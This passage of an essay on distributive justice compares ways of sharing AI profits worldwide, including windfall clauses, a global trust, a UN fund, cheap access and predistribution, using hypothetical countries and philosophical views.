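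UN India reports that in February 2026 UN chief António Guterres set a $3 billion target for the Global AI Fund. That is about 2% of the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, or 37 cents per person worldwide. In July he said he would soon present recommendations for the fund, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. By then, more than 20 countries had nominated centers for a separate network to share AI skills.

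Participants at a summit in Barbados in November 2026 proposed that governments, businesses and charities pay for regional pools of AI chips, which would give every country a basic level of computing power (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). A university in D could use such a pool to adapt a model to the local language without asking the developer.

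Access to finished models has spread without any international plan. Dennis and colleagues note that people in most countries could already use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. A developer could go further by releasing a model for anyone to download, or by charging less in poor countries. Huang and Manning, in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, suggest matching prices to what people in each place can pay.

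Suppose people in A pay $20 a month and the resident of D can afford $2. If serving her costs the developer $1 a month, it can charge her $2 and make a profit, so it has a commercial reason to serve her whether or not justice requires it. If serving her costs $5, someone has to pay the other $3. Customers in A might pay it through higher prices, or a fund might cover it.

Low prices are also useless to someone who cannot get online. If the resident of D is owed a material benefit and not just an opportunity, as Gabriel and Kasirzadeh hold, a sharing plan may have to provide a power line before it offers a discount.

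### Judging the plans

The table below compares five plans, assuming developers pay into the worldwide trust under a windfall clause. "Requires" means the view calls for the plan or another that does the same job. "Permits" means people who hold the view may support the plan but need not. "Objects" means the plan conflicts with claims that the view recognizes.

| View | Dividend in A | Windfall clause | Worldwide trust | UN fund | Cheap access |
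|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State coercion (Blake, Nagel) | Requires | Permits | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| Cooperation within a state (Freeman, Sangiovanni) | Requires | Permits | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| Agency argument (Meckled-Garcia) | Requires | Permits | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| Reciprocity across borders (Heaney) | Objects | Permits | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| Far-reaching effects | Objects | Permits | Disputed | Permits | Permits |
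| Worldwide equality (Caney, Tan) | Objects | Permits | Requires | Permits | Permits |
| Basic needs (Nagel, Nickel) | Permits, with aid | Permits | Requires | Permits | Permits |
| Freedom from domination (Pettit) | Permits | Objects | Depends on who runs it | Requires | Objects if A can cut it off |

A dividend can meet all that Blake thinks distributive justice requires of A, though better schools or higher wages might do so equally well. The data worker and the residents of C and D receive nothing, which Blake's view allows.

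Someone can hold the views in more than one row. Nagel appears in two because he thinks A owes its citizens fair shares and also owes starving people abroad enough to meet their basic needs. He could therefore support a dividend in A only if A also gave enough aid.

Defenders of worldwide equality object to the dividend because it reserves the gains for people who are already fairly well off. They require either a trust that pays the poorest first or a large enough program of government transfers. They can welcome the Windfall Clause as an improvement, but the developer with profits equal to 2% of world output would still keep nearly 90% of those profits.

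People who base claims on far-reaching effects may disagree about the trust. Those who think the whole world economy needs fair rules could require the trust. Those who consider only AI's effects would want income support for people who lost their jobs to AI, such as the call center staff in B, and the trust would not give these workers priority.

The Windfall Clause could do a great deal of good while giving its recipients no say. The resident of D could not vote on how a company spent the money, and she probably could not sue if it stopped paying. Pettit's followers would object to this even if the payments were generous. The developer could meet part of the objection by paying the money into a trust that has the power to sue the developer and whose trustees are elected by the recipients.

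The UN fund, by contrast, would barely affect anyone's income at $3 billion, but a regional pool of chips could make D less dependent on the developer. In the table, freedom from domination therefore requires the fund or something similar, while worldwide equality only permits it.

The plans also differ in which of the four people they would reach:

| Person | Dividend in A | Windfall clause | Worldwide trust | UN fund | Cheap access |
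|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen of A | Yes | Perhaps | Yes, but late | No | Pays full price |
| Data worker in B | No | Perhaps | Yes | Perhaps | Yes |
| Resident of C | No | Perhaps | Yes | Perhaps | If A allows it |
| Resident of D | No | Perhaps | Yes, among the first | Perhaps | If she can get online |

None of the plans pays the data worker for her work. The trust would treat her as a person with a low income, and she would receive the same amount if she had never labelled an image. Heaney's argument supports something closer to better wages or a tax that benefits foreign workers. *Democratising AI* (2023) presents sharing AI profits partly as a way to acknowledge the human labor behind the models, but it leaves open whether people should receive further compensation as a trained model keeps producing value.

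The resident of C may lose more from A's export controls than she gains from any of these plans. A payment from the trust would not let her country buy chips. A regional pool of chips might help, but A would probably refuse to license chips for a pool that C could use.

### Incentives to innovate

Developers who have to share their gains may have less reason to make them, as in the earlier tax example. O'Keefe and colleagues took this into account when setting their rates. Before tax, a company with profits equal to 2% of world output would keep 80 cents of each additional dollar, and no company would keep less than 50 cents. They also suggest that the clause could release companies from payments if the combined burden of the clause and taxes became too heavy.

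The clause could still weaken a company that signed if its rivals didn't, because the rivals could spend more on research. This is a reason for companies to sign together, or for governments to replace the clause with a tax. But O'Keefe and colleagues point out that persuading a few companies may be quicker than persuading a political majority, and that most taxes do not send money abroad.

Evasion may be a bigger problem. The clause applies to profits, and a developer that spends all its revenue on computing power makes none, however valuable its stock becomes. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that companies might use accounting tricks but think careful drafting could prevent some of them. A plan that collects shares instead of a portion of profits avoids this problem, because owners cannot easily make their shares look worthless to a fund and valuable to everyone else.

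### Capture by governments

Money sent to D may never reach the people it is for. A ruling family could keep it or spend it on the police. A fund could avoid this by paying people directly through their phones, but it would need a reliable list of recipients and the government's permission to operate. It could also pay for vaccines or power lines, which are harder to steal than cash.

Governments in rich countries can misuse these plans too. Dennis and colleagues warn that a powerful country could use benefit sharing to pressure weaker ones. Country A might offer Country D cheap models in return for its vote at the UN, and later threaten to withdraw them. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, think the rivalry between the United States and China makes this likely.

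They also point out that poorer countries share genetic material with researchers in rich ones under international agreements, but usually fail to get the benefits in return, such as the products that rich countries develop for pandemics. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that countries with something to bargain with should press for better terms. India, for example, was OpenAI's second-largest market in 2025. This approach offers less to the resident of D, because her country has little that A needs. Her best chance may be for D to join a group of countries that includes one like India.

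### Security risks

Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing AI widely might also spread dangerous capabilities or push developers to compete less carefully. If an advanced model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer could have good reason not to let everyone download it, even if most people wanted it for schoolwork.

This objection applies to some plans much more than others. A can send money to D without giving anyone there a dangerous model. The developer can also run the model on its own machines, block harmful requests and sell the rest of the service cheaply. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with low-risk options, such as internet connections and applications for health or education.

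The safest form of access, however, leaves D most dependent, because the developer or A could cut it off. Neither could cut off a school with its own copy of the model, but the developer could no longer stop anyone from misusing that copy. One compromise would be to release older, less dangerous models and guarantee access to the newest ones by treaty. D would still depend on A to keep the treaty, but if A broke it, D would still have the older models.

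Countries could also offer others access to AI's benefits in return for following safety rules, as Dennis and colleagues suggest. This might give A a selfish reason to share, but it would favor countries whose cooperation A needs. If nobody in D could build a dangerous model, A would gain little by offering D this deal.

### Ownership before the gains arrive

Huang, of Anthropic, and Manning, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, think that plans to redistribute the gains later may come too late, because by the time a windfall clause or a basic income is needed, the owners of AI may be powerful enough to avoid paying. They want people to own productive assets and have the skills to use AI before then, an approach they call predistribution. Their model is the American GI Bill of 1944, which gave returning soldiers education, housing and business loans that helped them earn their own incomes.

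Huang and Manning draw on Rawls, who preferred a society in which most people own some capital to one in which a few own it and the state supports everyone else. Rawls had a single society in mind, but they would also give poorer countries electricity, internet connections and computing power.

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) explains why ownership might be more secure than a promised income. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here includes robots that could take over most human work. Workers can now put pressure on governments and employers by striking, but they would lose this power if machines did all the work. People who received a basic income would then depend on the state to keep paying it. Shareholders would have votes in the company and receive dividends even if it moved abroad.

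Trammell and Ho also give a reason to doubt that ownership is essential. Rich countries have long made large payments to elderly and disabled people whose labor has little market value. But elderly citizens can vote, while the resident of D cannot vote in A, so a basic income paid by A would be much less secure for her than for a citizen. For her, it would be closer to philanthropy, which Trammell and Ho place at the bottom of their scale of control. Ownership should therefore matter more to outsiders than to citizens, although the proposals for it mostly concern citizens.

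Early ownership would do little for the immediate needs of someone living on $3 a day. If everyone alive had received an equal share of Anthropic in November 2026, when it was worth $1.5 trillion, each share would have been worth about $183. She would have good reason to sell hers at once, since it would bring in two months' income. If the rules forbade her to sell, she would have to wait for dividends, and Anthropic's current operating profit comes to less than $1 a year per person.

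She might do better with a payment now and shares she could sell only later. A public fund in D could hold and vote the shares for her, but she would then have to trust D's government. Holding them in her own name would avoid that risk, but A's courts would still decide whether the developer had to pay her. A might well respect a foreign shareholder's property for longer than it would keep up foreign aid, because investors in A would also worry if it began confiscating shares.
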